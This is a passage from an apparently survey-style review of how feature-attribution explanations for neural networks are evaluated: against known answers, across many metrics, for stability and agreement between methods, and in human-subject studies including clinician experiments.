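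LIME's low averages are misleading. Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a list of important and unimportant pixels, without degrees of importance, so they entered zeros for correctness and contrastivity. On completeness, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91, about as well as integrated gradients. LIME does produce a coefficient for each part of the image, so other researchers might have scored it on all three criteria.

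Every method was weak on correctness. A score of 0.5 means no correlation, so the scores look better than they are. Integrated gradients scored 0.59 on ResNet-50, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of only 0.18 with the measured effects. The best result, from RISE on the vision transformer, corresponds to a correlation of 0.58. The methods tended to find the important parts but ranked them poorly.

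FunnyBirds gives better evidence than CLEVR-XAI about what the network uses, because its researchers measured this. For the three networks in the table, removing a background object lowered the logit by 5 percent or more in about 1 percent of cases or fewer. However, the correctness test removes one part at a time, so, like occlusion, it can underestimate the importance of parts that duplicate each other.

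### Labels that follow a known rule

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, compared 13 methods on images they labelled with their own rule, based on visual features such as how often a shape appears. They placed the shapes on backgrounds of regular lines, a single wood texture, or textures drawn from a collection of 5,640. They used the default settings for every method.

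They compared each heatmap with the correct one in two ways, treating both maps as probability distributions. The earth mover's distance measures how much of the score has to move, and how far, to turn one map into the other. The similarity score adds up the smaller of the two values at each pixel, so identical maps score 1.

| Method | Distance, lines (low is better) | Similarity, lines (high is better) | Distance, varied textures | Similarity, varied textures |
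|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.099 | 0.022 | 0.202 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.035 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.245 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.030 | 0.144 |
| Gradient map | 0.074 | 0.061 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.084 | 0.256 | 0.038 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.442 | 0.031 | 0.281 | 0.041 |
| RISE | 0.913 | 0.031 | 0.302 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.025 | 0.394 | 0.015 |

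LRP came first or second on both measures with all three backgrounds. Guided backpropagation had the smallest distance on the lines but came seventh on similarity, which is more sensitive to small scores scattered over the background. Grad-CAM came sixth on distance and second on similarity.

The perturbation methods did badly, but their results depended heavily on the background. RISE's distance fell from 0.913 on the lines to 0.302 on the varied textures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that a network trained on many backgrounds learns to ignore them, so masking part of an image is less likely to produce an input unlike its training data. If so, the poor results on the lines are partly due to the network and the default replacement values.

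The researchers knew the rule that determined the labels, but not how the network recognised the shapes. It was an ordinary convolutional network, trained until its predictions were nearly perfect, and it could have recognised a shape from one corner. A faithful map would then mark only that corner and score poorly. The test also did not compare maps for different outputs, so guided backpropagation could score well by marking the shapes regardless of which output it was meant to explain.

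Building the model by hand removes this doubt, but researchers have proposed it much less often. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, counted 12 publications that check explanations against a transparent model and 119 that use datasets with known answers. The example network shows that even a transparent model does not settle how to divide the credit. *Finding the right XAI method* (Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that each explanation method would have its own correct answer, because the methods rest on different mathematical concepts.

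### Many metrics at once

Several software packages let researchers score explanation methods on many metrics. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared five of them in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*. Quantus, by Hedström and colleagues, has the broadest range of the five. The paper lists nine Quantus metrics for faithfulness, six for localisation (whether the scores fall in a marked region), four for robustness to changes in the input, three for complexity (how many features share the score), three for mathematical properties such as completeness, and two for randomisation.

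Two other benchmarks are narrower. Dembinsky and colleagues count 11 metrics in OpenXAI, covering faithfulness and stability, and 20 in LATEC, covering faithfulness, robustness and complexity in computer vision. Such collections make comparisons easier to repeat, but they do not show which metric to believe when two disagree. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) cite LATEC as evidence that metrics often give conflicting results.

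Bommer and colleagues compared explanation methods in climate science, using networks trained to recognise the decade from a simulated map of one year's temperatures. LRP, integrated gradients and gradient × input scored better on faithfulness and complexity than the gradient, SmoothGrad and two other sensitivity methods, but worse on randomisation. This reversal held for both a fully connected and a convolutional network, although other results depended on the network.

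The reversal is consistent with the randomisation experiments on photographs, where multiplying by the input kept the image's outlines in the maps. A climate researcher who ranked methods by randomisation tests alone would therefore tend to choose the less faithful ones.

Pereira and colleagues tested LIME, Kernel SHAP and feature ablation, a form of occlusion, on 32 tabular datasets. The quality of the explanations seemed to depend mainly on the complexity of the dataset and the distribution of its features, and less on how well the model predicted. Their models included logistic regression and random forests, so the result may not carry over to deep networks.

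### DeepFaith and its ten metrics

DeepFaith trains a second network to produce explanations. For images, Guo and colleagues first generated explanations with 14 existing methods, scored them on ten faithfulness metrics and discarded those that did badly on any metric. The second network learned to imitate the rest. It then learned to make its feature scores correlate with the effect of removing groups of features.

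They compared it with other methods on 12 tasks with images, text and tabular data. The table shows each method's average rank over the ten metrics on the image tasks, from 1 (best) to 15 (worst). DeiT is a vision transformer, and the other two networks are convolutional.

| Method | Eye scans: DeiT | Eye scans: EfficientNet | Eye scans: ResNet | ImageNet: DeiT | ImageNet: EfficientNet | ImageNet: ResNet |
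|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaith | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| LRP | 12.0 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 10.2 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.8 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Gradient × input | 5.7 | 12.3 | 12.2 | 5.3 | 12.9 | 10.7 |
| Occlusion | 8.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 9.6 | 10.9 |
| Guided backpropagation | 12.3 | 6.5 | 7.6 | 11.4 | 10.3 | 10.4 |
| Gradient map | 13.2 | 11.0 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 11.1 | 10.6 |

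LRP and gradient × input each ranked similarly on the two image collections, but their order reversed between the convolutional networks and the transformer. On the convolutional networks, LRP ranked second or third and gradient × input ranked last or second to last. On the transformer, gradient × input ranked third or fourth and LRP was among the five worst. In FunnyBirds, however, gradient × input did worst on the transformer, so this pattern depends on the benchmark.

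The settings may explain part of LRP's fall. The paper lists a single γ of 0.25, but Achtibat and colleagues reported that γ needs adjusting for vision transformers. LIME and Kernel SHAP had only 10 samples per explanation, far fewer than LIME normally uses, so their ranks are weak evidence of how well they can perform.

DeepFaith had the best average rank on all 12 tasks, tied with occlusion on two text tasks. But the same ten metrics were used to select the training examples and to grade the explanations. The result shows that a network can learn to score well on these metrics, not that the metrics measure faithfulness.

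Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation would be optimal on all ten metrics if the sums of its scores ranked every group of features by its effect on the output. The proof assumes that such scores exist, but for some models they don't. Suppose again that C adds 1 to the output, while A and B add 3 together but nothing alone. Removing B lowers the output by 3 and removing C lowers it by 1, so B needs a higher score than C. But removing A and C lowers it by 4, and removing A and B lowers it by only 3, so C needs a higher score than B.

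### Flow-based attributions

Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, tested a newer family of methods based on integrated gradients. These methods use an image generator to find a curved path from random noise to the photograph, instead of following a straight line from a black image. This changes both the reference and the path, so an improvement could come from either.

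Kavak and Wachinger tested the effects of the reference and the path separately on three image collections and two networks, using nine metrics and two generators. When they kept the generator's reference but straightened the path, results with the first generator improved in 33 of 48 comparisons and got worse in 3. With the second, they improved in 10 and got worse in 13, with no detectable difference in the rest. They then replaced the generator's reference with ordinary random noise, again using a straight path. For the first generator, this did better than the full flow-based method in 40 comparisons and worse in none. For the second, it did better in 23 and worse in 5. The curved path therefore had no consistent benefit, and plain noise was at least as good a reference as the generator's.

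Averaging integrated gradients over 16 noise references performed best of 15 methods on seven of the nine metrics. The table shows four of the metrics. Faithfulness correlation measures how well the summed scores of random groups of pixels predict the effect of removing those pixels. The pointing game checks whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object. The last column shows the similarity between the maps for two different classes.

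| Method | Deletion (low is better) | Faithfulness correlation (high is better) | Pointing game (high is better) | Similarity between classes (low is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.024 | 0.709 | 0.612 |
| Integrated gradients, 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.207 | 0.851 | 0.400 |
| Guided backpropagation (ResNet-50 only) | 0.171 | 0.000 | 0.837 | 0.980 |
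| Guided Grad-CAM (ResNet-50 only) | 0.218 | −0.002 | 0.909 | 0.860 |

The version with 16 references takes 16 times as many gradient computations as a version with one. The deletion test may also favour it, because the test replaces pixels with the average colour of the training images, which is probably closer to the average of the noise than to black. The replacement colour cannot explain why the version with 16 references beats the black reference on the last two metrics, which do not replace any pixels.

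Kavak and Wachinger also point out that DiffIG's developers trained it to choose paths that would score well on a combination of insertion and deletion, then evaluated it on the same combination. In the developers' own experiments, DiffIG kept 96 to 99 percent of its best score with this guidance switched off, so the tuning contributed little.

### Which criteria researchers measure

Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 publications that proposed a way to evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorted the proposals into 41 groups. Eighteen groups directly measure faithfulness and 12 measure plausibility. Only two measure consistency across repeated runs, two measure whether a method can explain every case, and one measures efficiency.

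A criterion with few groups is not necessarily neglected. The single group for efficiency, execution time, appears in 34 publications. The number of publications per group gives another view:

| What the group measures | Publications |
|---|---|
| Agreement with a known answer | 119 |
| Effect of removing features in order of their scores | 75 |
| Size of the explanation | 51 |
| Change after small changes to the input | 19 |
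| Sensitivity to the method's own settings | 6 |
| Change after randomising the model's weights | 5 |
| Change after randomising the training labels | 2 |

These figures count original proposals, not how often each metric is used, so a popular test with few variants gets a low count. The low count for settings is still worrying, because changing only the reference raised the score of integrated gradients from 0.27 to 0.71 on CLEVR-XAI.

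The largest group also mixes different kinds of known answers. Some of its datasets use regions that people marked as important, which tests plausibility. A faithful map would fail such a test if the network recognised birds by the sky.

### What an average rank can hide

Some researchers reduce many metrics to a single average, although Dembinsky and colleagues found no agreement on how to do this. A plain average weights each kind of metric by how many of that kind are included. Averaging all 27 metrics in Quantus would give faithfulness four and a half times the weight of randomisation, only because the toolkit has nine faithfulness metrics and two randomisation metrics.

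Ranks also omit the size of the scores, so a method can rank well with low scores if the other methods did worse. On ImageNet with DeiT, DeepFaith had the best average rank, but its faithfulness correlation was 0.026, where 1 would be perfect.

Suppose researchers compare 15 methods on ten metrics, one of which measures whether the map depends on the class. A method that comes second on nine metrics and last on the class metric has an average rank of 3.3. It ranks above a method that comes fourth on all ten, even if it produces identical maps for the classes "cat" and "dog".

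Whether such a failure matters depends on what the explanation is for. Guided Grad-CAM had the best pointing game result in Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, so it may be enough for someone who only wants to locate an object. Someone who wants to know why the network chose one breed of cat over another needs a map that changes with the breed, and should rule out methods that fail this test before looking at any average.

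## Stability of explanations and agreement between methods

Someone who distrusts a heatmap can compare it with another one, even without knowing the correct explanation. The second heatmap can come from a nearly identical input, another run of the same method, or a different method. The two may differ because the network responds differently to the nearby input, because the new run draws different random samples, or because the other method measures something different.

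### Two measures of stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, compare the change in the scores φ with the change in the input. Their local Lipschitz estimate is the largest ratio they can find within a distance ε of x:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, for ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε.

Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) proposed in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, leaves out the division:

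SENS(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, for ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r.

The example network shows how the two differ. Its output is 1.9 at both (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1), but h2 is active only at the first input.

| Method | Scores at (1.1, 1) | Scores at (0.9, 1) | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (−1, 3) | (1, 1) | 2.83 |
| LRP, basic rule | (−1.1, 3) | (0.9, 1) | 2.83 |
| SmoothGrad, noise 0.5 | (−0.11, 2.11) | (0.11, 1.88) | 0.32 |
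| Occlusion | (0.9, 3) | (0.9, 2.8) | 0.20 |
| Shapley values | (−0.1, 2) | (0, 1.9) | 0.14 |
| LRP, positive-only rule | (1.00, 0.90) | (0.90, 1.00) | 0.13 |
| Guided backpropagation | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

The inputs are 0.2 apart, so the ratio for the gradient is 14. At (1.01, 1) and (0.99, 1), the gradient changes by the same amount over a tenth of the distance, so the ratio is 141. The Lipschitz estimate therefore has no upper limit near a point where a ReLU switches, while the maximum sensitivity stays at 2.83. Yeh and colleagues prefer maximum sensitivity partly for this reason.

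Guided backpropagation is perfectly stable here because its scores don't reflect what changed. Raising x1 lowers the output at the first point and increases it at the second. The gradient, basic LRP and SmoothGrad scores for x1 change sign accordingly, while the guided backpropagation score stays at 1. Occlusion scores also barely change, but they do reflect the network's behavior. They measure the effect of setting an input to zero, which is almost the same at both points. Neither measure can distinguish these two reasons for a low value, and a method that gives the same scores at every point gets the best possible result on both.

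### Changing the heatmap without changing the output

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel of 512 ImageNet photographs by 8 brightness levels without changing the predicted classes. On average, fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from the gradient, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. The overall shape of the heatmaps changed much less, so the low overlap overstates the change a viewer would notice. Changes designed to alter the heatmap had a much stronger effect. One moved the highlighted area from a truck to a cloud above it.

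Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an image can be altered to produce a heatmap chosen in advance. They used gradient descent to adjust a photograph of a dog until its heatmap matched that of a cat, with a second term in the loss to keep the network's outputs the same. This worked for all six methods they tried on VGG-16, including the gradient, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and a version of LRP that used the positive-only rule in all but the first layer. The change to each image was barely visible, and the outputs typically changed by about 0.001.

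An explanation method can be insensitive to the model and still be unstable. Guided backpropagation and LRP maps hardly respond to changes in a network's upper layers, but they depend on which neurons are active in the lower layers, and a small change to the image can alter that. The example network has too few neurons to show this effect. On ImageNet, Yeh and colleagues measured a maximum sensitivity of 1.09 for guided backpropagation and 1.16 for the gradient, after multiplying both by the input.

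### Curvature

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the instability geometrically. Inputs with the same output form a surface, like a contour line on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction but not the output. In the example network, the inputs with an output of 1.9 lie on two straight lines that meet at (0.95, 0.95). The gradient turns by 63 degrees at this corner, and the points (1.1, 1) and (0.9, 1) lie on either side of the corner.

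For the gradient scaled to length 1, which we can call n, they proved that

‖n(x) − n(x′)‖ ≤ |λ| · d(x, x′),

where λ is the strongest curvature in the area and d is the distance measured along the surface. The theorem needs a smooth network, so it replaces the ReLU with the softplus function, (1/β)·log(1 + e^(βt)), which rounds off the corner. A smaller β makes the curve gentler and lowers the bound. Ghorbani and colleagues add that large inputs are especially vulnerable, because invisible changes to a great many pixels can add up to a large change in the gradient.

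A possible remedy is therefore to use softplus when computing the explanation and keep the original network for the prediction. With β = 1, the gradients in the example become (−0.16, 1.94) and (−0.08, 1.82), which are almost the same. However, the second gives x1 a negative score at a point where raising x1 increases the original network's output. The explanation is stable because it describes a smoother network. Dombrowski and colleagues found that lowering β recovered the original heatmaps of manipulated images for every method they tested, including LRP.

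SmoothGrad has a similar effect. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) derives a Lipschitz bound for it that tightens as the noise increases. Smoothing can also preserve or improve an explanation's faithfulness, at least by some measures. On handwritten digits, Yeh and colleagues found that it cut the gradient's maximum sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. In all their comparisons, smoothing either improved these two measures or left them unchanged. For Sarpong and Commey, the real conflict is between describing the network at one point and describing its average behaviour around that point.

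Ghorbani and colleagues argue that the network itself is fragile, since the gradient correctly measures its sensitivity at each input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A developer tracing an error needs to see unstable influences, including background noise that affected the output. Someone using the network to learn about the phenomenon it models may need an explanation that is more stable than the network.

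### Changing a few edges in a graph

Graph explanations can be just as fragile. Li, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile*, added or deleted edges in the graph to change the explanation while keeping the prediction correct. The attack could not delete edges in the original explanation, because that would have made the task trivial. In some cases, changing two edges replaced 70 percent of the edges in the explanation.

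Li (2025), in *Trustworthy anomaly detection for smart manufacturing*, reports a similar attack on artificial graphs with known explanations, designed to fool PGExplainer. On one dataset, flipping about six edges per explained node also reduced GNNExplainer's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.40 and GNN-LRP's from 0.71 to 0.39. Flipping 15 edges at random had almost no effect on PGExplainer, so ordinary errors in the data may do little harm. The attack rarely changed the predicted labels, but it moved the probabilities by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.01 for the random flips, so the network was responding to the changed edges and part of the change in the explanations may have been justified.

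*Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks* (2025) gives a robustness guarantee for explanations of predictions about whole graphs. Its method divides the graph into parts, explains the prediction for each part and combines the results by voting, so a limited number of changed edges can affect only a limited number of votes. The prediction also comes from a vote, so the guarantee applies to this combined classifier and not to the original network. Extending the guarantee to predictions about single nodes remains an open problem.

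### Variation between runs

The gradient, LRP and occlusion each give the same scores on every run. LIME and sampled Shapley values vary between runs because they use random samples, but only if features interact. If a network only added up a separate effect for each feature, Shapley sampling would give each feature the same credit in every feature order, and LIME would fit the same linear model to any adequate sample.

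In the example network at (2, 1), the inputs do interact. When LIME uses 100 random copies and halves a copy's weight for each removed input, its score for x1 has a standard deviation of about 0.09, close to the 0.1 for a Shapley value estimated from 100 feature orders. With 3,000 copies, LIME's standard deviation falls to 0.02. Both standard deviations are inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving them takes four times as many model calls.

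The usual way to reduce variation between runs is to add samples until the scores stabilize. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) needed 3,000 samples for LIME on tabular data and 500 on short news texts. For a dataset with seven features, they used all 128 feature sets to calculate exact Shapley values. Fixing the random seed also makes runs agree, but it hides the sampling error without reducing it.

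Sampling noise can also distort stability tests. If it changes one score by 0.1 between two inputs that are 0.01 apart, the Lipschitz estimate is at least 10, even if the network behaves identically at both. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that perturbation methods were less stable than gradient methods, and that LIME was particularly unstable on digits. Some of that difference may come from sampling noise.

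In GNNExplainer, the randomness comes from the initial edge weights. The neighbour C from the earlier example sends the message 0, so it has no effect on the prediction. The size penalty pushes C's weight down, but the entropy penalty pushes it up if it starts above 1/2. With a strength of α = 0.01 for the size penalty and β = 0.1 for the entropy penalty, the two balance at a weight of about 0.525. If C's weight starts above this value, it rises to 1 and the explanation includes C; otherwise it falls to 0. This may be one reason why reruns of GNNExplainer gave such different rankings in the edge-removal tests.

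Starting every weight at 1/2 would remove this variation and, in this case, correctly exclude C. Alternatively, users can average the weights over many random starts. C would then get an intermediate weight, which would at least show that its place in the explanation was uncertain.

Explanations also vary when the network is retrained. In *How Good is your Explanation?*, Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020) trained several networks on overlapping parts of a dataset and compared their explanations of the same image. The explanations were more similar for networks designed so that their output cannot change faster than their input. However, explanations should differ if the networks rely on different features.

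### The disagreement problem

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation methods. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. All but one thought the scores were not comparable between methods. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

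The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The last column below compares two sets of LRP scores for the example network at (2, 1), with k = 2. The basic rule gives (−2, 3), and the positive-only rule gives (2/3, 1/3).

| Measure | What it calculates | Basic and positive-only LRP |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 1 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both at the same rank | 0 |
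| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same rank and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation over chosen features | −1 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs in the same order | 0 |

Feature agreement is 1 only because there are two features to choose from. The same problem affects one of the study's main comparisons, which used the top five of seven features in COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. Two random choices of five features would share 71 percent of them on average.

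Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient × input and integrated gradients. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed closely with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients, but the two pairs agreed poorly with each other. We would expect this if the methods work correctly, because the first pair measures rates of change and the second measures contributions.

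Disagreement was greater on news texts, where most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10 percent of the top 11 words at the same rank. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 over large image segments, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had one of 0.001 over single pixels. Feature size therefore affects how much methods appear to disagree. Sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of this, since the researchers used large samples.

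They then showed pairs of explanations for COMPAS predictions to 25 people from universities and companies, and asked which they would rely on when the two disagreed. Kernel SHAP was the favourite. Participants often justified their choice by citing the method's theory or publication date, or by saying that its explanation matched their intuition. Fourteen had encountered disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven had personal rules for choosing a method, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring a property such as faithfulness.

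### Attempts to reduce disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure it. Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, imagine two explanations of why a model judged "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great" to be positive. Both score "great" at 0.8 or higher and the other six words between 0.01 and 0.06, but they rank those six words in opposite orders. Kendall's rank correlation is −0.43, although the explanations are practically the same. Pearson's correlation, which uses the sizes of the scores, is 0.99, but it can hide real differences among the other words when one word dominates.

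Changing the measure did not make the methods agree on DistilBERT, a small transformer, where the Pearson correlation between DeepLIFT and integrated gradients was no higher than 0.27 on any of four text datasets. Jukić and colleagues suspected that the networks mixed information from different words too thoroughly for the methods to separate, so they retrained the networks with a penalty that kept each word's internal vector close to its input vector. In an LSTM, an older type of network, the penalty raised the average Pearson correlation between methods on all four datasets, in one case from 0.52 to 0.93, generally with little loss of accuracy.

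*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) goes further and makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can choose how much disagreement to accept. Both approaches produce a different network, so they may help someone who is free to choose the network, but they cannot show which explanation of the original network was right. Training for agreement could also produce a network for which two methods are wrong in the same way.

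Jukić and colleagues argue that a trained model can have only one ranking of its features, so if two methods disagree, at least one must be unfaithful. The investment model is a counterexample, because its gradient and its contributions rank the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

In ReLU networks without biases, gradient × input, basic LRP and integrated gradients with a zero reference must give identical scores, so any difference points to a programming error or too few integration steps. SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that adds continuous noise also converge to the same scores if they use the same noise. But agreement between related methods is weak evidence that they are right. Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network both give (1, 1) for the example network at (2, 1), because they discard the same negative signal.

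When methods disagree, users can often turn the scores into a prediction and test it. Running the example network once more with only x1 set to zero confirms the effect that occlusion gives for that change. But further runs can't settle whether to use basic LRP or the Shapley values to divide the output between the two inputs.

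## Studies of whether explanations help people

Most studies of human usefulness give people one of four tasks, with and without explanations:

- People predict what the model will output for a new input, or how its output will change after an edit to the input.
- People see the model's answer and judge whether it is right.
- People look for a fault in the model, such as reliance on the background of a photograph.
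- People make a decision themselves, for example a diagnosis, with the model's answer as advice.

Small design choices can change what a task measures. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people looked at heatmaps and chose the class they thought the model was focusing on. A sharp outline of a horse makes that easy, but it gives little indication of what the model will do with the next photograph. Some researchers therefore show explanations only while people are learning about the model, and remove them for the test.

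People who see heatmaps may do better only because they study the pictures more carefully. A good experiment therefore compares them with two control groups, one that sees no explanations and one that sees fake heatmaps that do not depend on the model.

### Why ratings are not enough

Many studies ask people for their opinion of explanations instead of testing them on a task. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information and made them trust the classification. *GraphXAIN* (2024) asked researchers and practitioners eight similar questions about explanations of graph networks. In *Multi-objective Explanations of GNN Predictions* (2021), people judged how well a subgraph reproduced a prediction, but they could see the network's predictions for both graphs and did not have to predict anything.

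Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether people's ratings of explanations predict how useful the explanations are. Students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the reasons behind a model's output, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of the same input. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students who rated an explanation higher were more likely to predict correctly.

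People also overestimate how much they have understood. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describe a study of 27 ophthalmologists who often rated their understanding higher than it was. People also like having explanations. Participants in *HIVE* (2021) said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percent more accurate, although the explanations had not helped them much with the task.

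### Predicting the model

*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested LRP heatmaps on 64 people with a technical background. For each of 14 photographs, participants predicted whether a version of VGG16 would detect a cat or a horse. To prepare, they looked at 12 similar photographs and the network's result for each. Half of the participants also saw LRP heatmaps of those photographs.

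The group with heatmaps predicted 60.7 percent of the results correctly, and the group without them 55.1 percent. The difference is about half a standard deviation and just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The gain is less than one extra correct answer over 14 photographs.

The heatmaps had a larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network used, 84 percent of the heatmap group's answers were features with a specific location in the image, such as ears or legs, compared with 55 percent of the other group's. Heatmaps can't mark general properties such as contrast and may have drawn attention away from them.

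Both groups were bad at predicting the network's mistakes. They correctly predicted 47 percent of its false detections and 37 percent of its missed objects, where guessing would give 50 percent. People expected the network to be right on 67 percent of the photographs, but the researchers had chosen a set on which it was right only 43 percent of the time.

The study used LRP's alpha-beta rule with α = 2. Sixt and colleagues found that most rules of this kind produce maps that hardly depend on a network's upper layers, so another version of LRP might have helped people more or less than this one did.

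Hase and Bansal tested LIME and four other explanation methods with 32 students, using film reviews and census records from which a network predicted income. Students predicted the network's outputs, studied explanations, and then predicted the same outputs again. LIME raised their accuracy by 11 percentage points on the income data, with a margin of error of about 9 points, but by only 1 point on the reviews. No other method clearly helped on either dataset. The study tested ten combinations of method and dataset, so the gain from LIME on the income data could easily be chance. If no method worked, ten independent tests at the 5 percent level would still produce at least one false positive 40 percent of the time.

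In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit texts during training and see how the model's predictions and explanations changed. The explanations did not help them predict the model's output on new texts, and their guesses were only slightly better than chance. This was true even for a linear model, for which a word's weight describes its effect exactly.

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) report the strongest positive result in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*. They recruited 1,150 people online and gave each person one explanation method, no explanation, or a fake heatmap that marked eye-catching regions without using the model. After every five training images, participants predicted the model's output for seven new images without seeing explanations.

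There were three classification problems. In the first, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background. The second was to distinguish leaves of two plant families that look alike to a layperson. The third was to tell kit foxes from red foxes, and the network was wrong on half of the images. The table shows people's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement.

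| Explanation | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient map | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Fake heatmap | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

For the huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM raised average accuracy from about 62 to 82 percent. Fake heatmaps did not help, so closer attention alone does not explain the gain. No method helped with the foxes, and the best method varied by problem.

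Colin and colleagues think that heatmaps failed on the foxes because they show where to look but not what to look for. If the network uses the ears to identify both species, a heatmap marks the ears each time, and the viewer still has to work out which ear shape indicates which species. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the marked regions looked similar in the two classes. But they tested only three classification problems, so any other difference between the fox problem and the other two could produce the same pattern.

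### Judging whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people whether a classifier had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence. Some groups also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM, from Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi's learned masks, or from a program that marks the most prominent object without using the classifier. Another group saw the three most similar training images from the predicted class. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements.

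| Shown in addition | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Learned mask | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Three similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

The similar images helped people more than any heatmap did on ImageNet, but both they and the learned masks made people perform significantly worse on the dog breeds.

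These averages come from a deliberately difficult set of images, a third of which the researchers had altered to fool the classifier. When Nguyen and colleagues left those out and weighted the rest to match ordinary ImageNet photographs, heatmaps looked better. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8 percent of the time, and the best heatmap group was right 88.8 percent of the time. But all three kinds of heatmap did well, including the one that ignored the classifier, so some of the gain may come from pointing out the object rather than explaining the network.

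The researchers repeated the experiment with 11 machine learning specialists. The five who used Grad-CAM were right 68 percent of the time, and the six who used similar images were right 77 percent of the time. The groups were tiny, but experience with heatmaps did not obviously make the heatmaps more useful.

*HIVE* tested whether explanations help people tell a correct prediction from incorrect ones. Participants saw four possible predictions for one image, each with its explanation but without the class name, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The study covered Grad-CAM and three networks with built-in explanations, so the difficulty is not specific to post-hoc methods.

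### Experiments with clinicians

Ud Din and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The studies had 861 participants in total, but 33 of the 51 had ten or fewer. Heatmaps and other attributions were by far the most common type of explanation, appearing in 37 studies.

Most results were positive. Explanations improved understanding in 25 of the 33 studies that measured it, trust in 24 of 33, and diagnostic decisions in 23 of 34. The last figure overstates the value of explanations, because some studies compared an AI with explanations to no AI at all. One that the review counts as positive had 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans in three conditions:

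| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 82.5% |
| AI prediction | 87.7% |
| AI prediction and SmoothGrad heatmap | 88.5% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the prediction. The last step was not statistically significant, and 31 percent of the changes neurosurgeons made because of the heatmaps were wrong.

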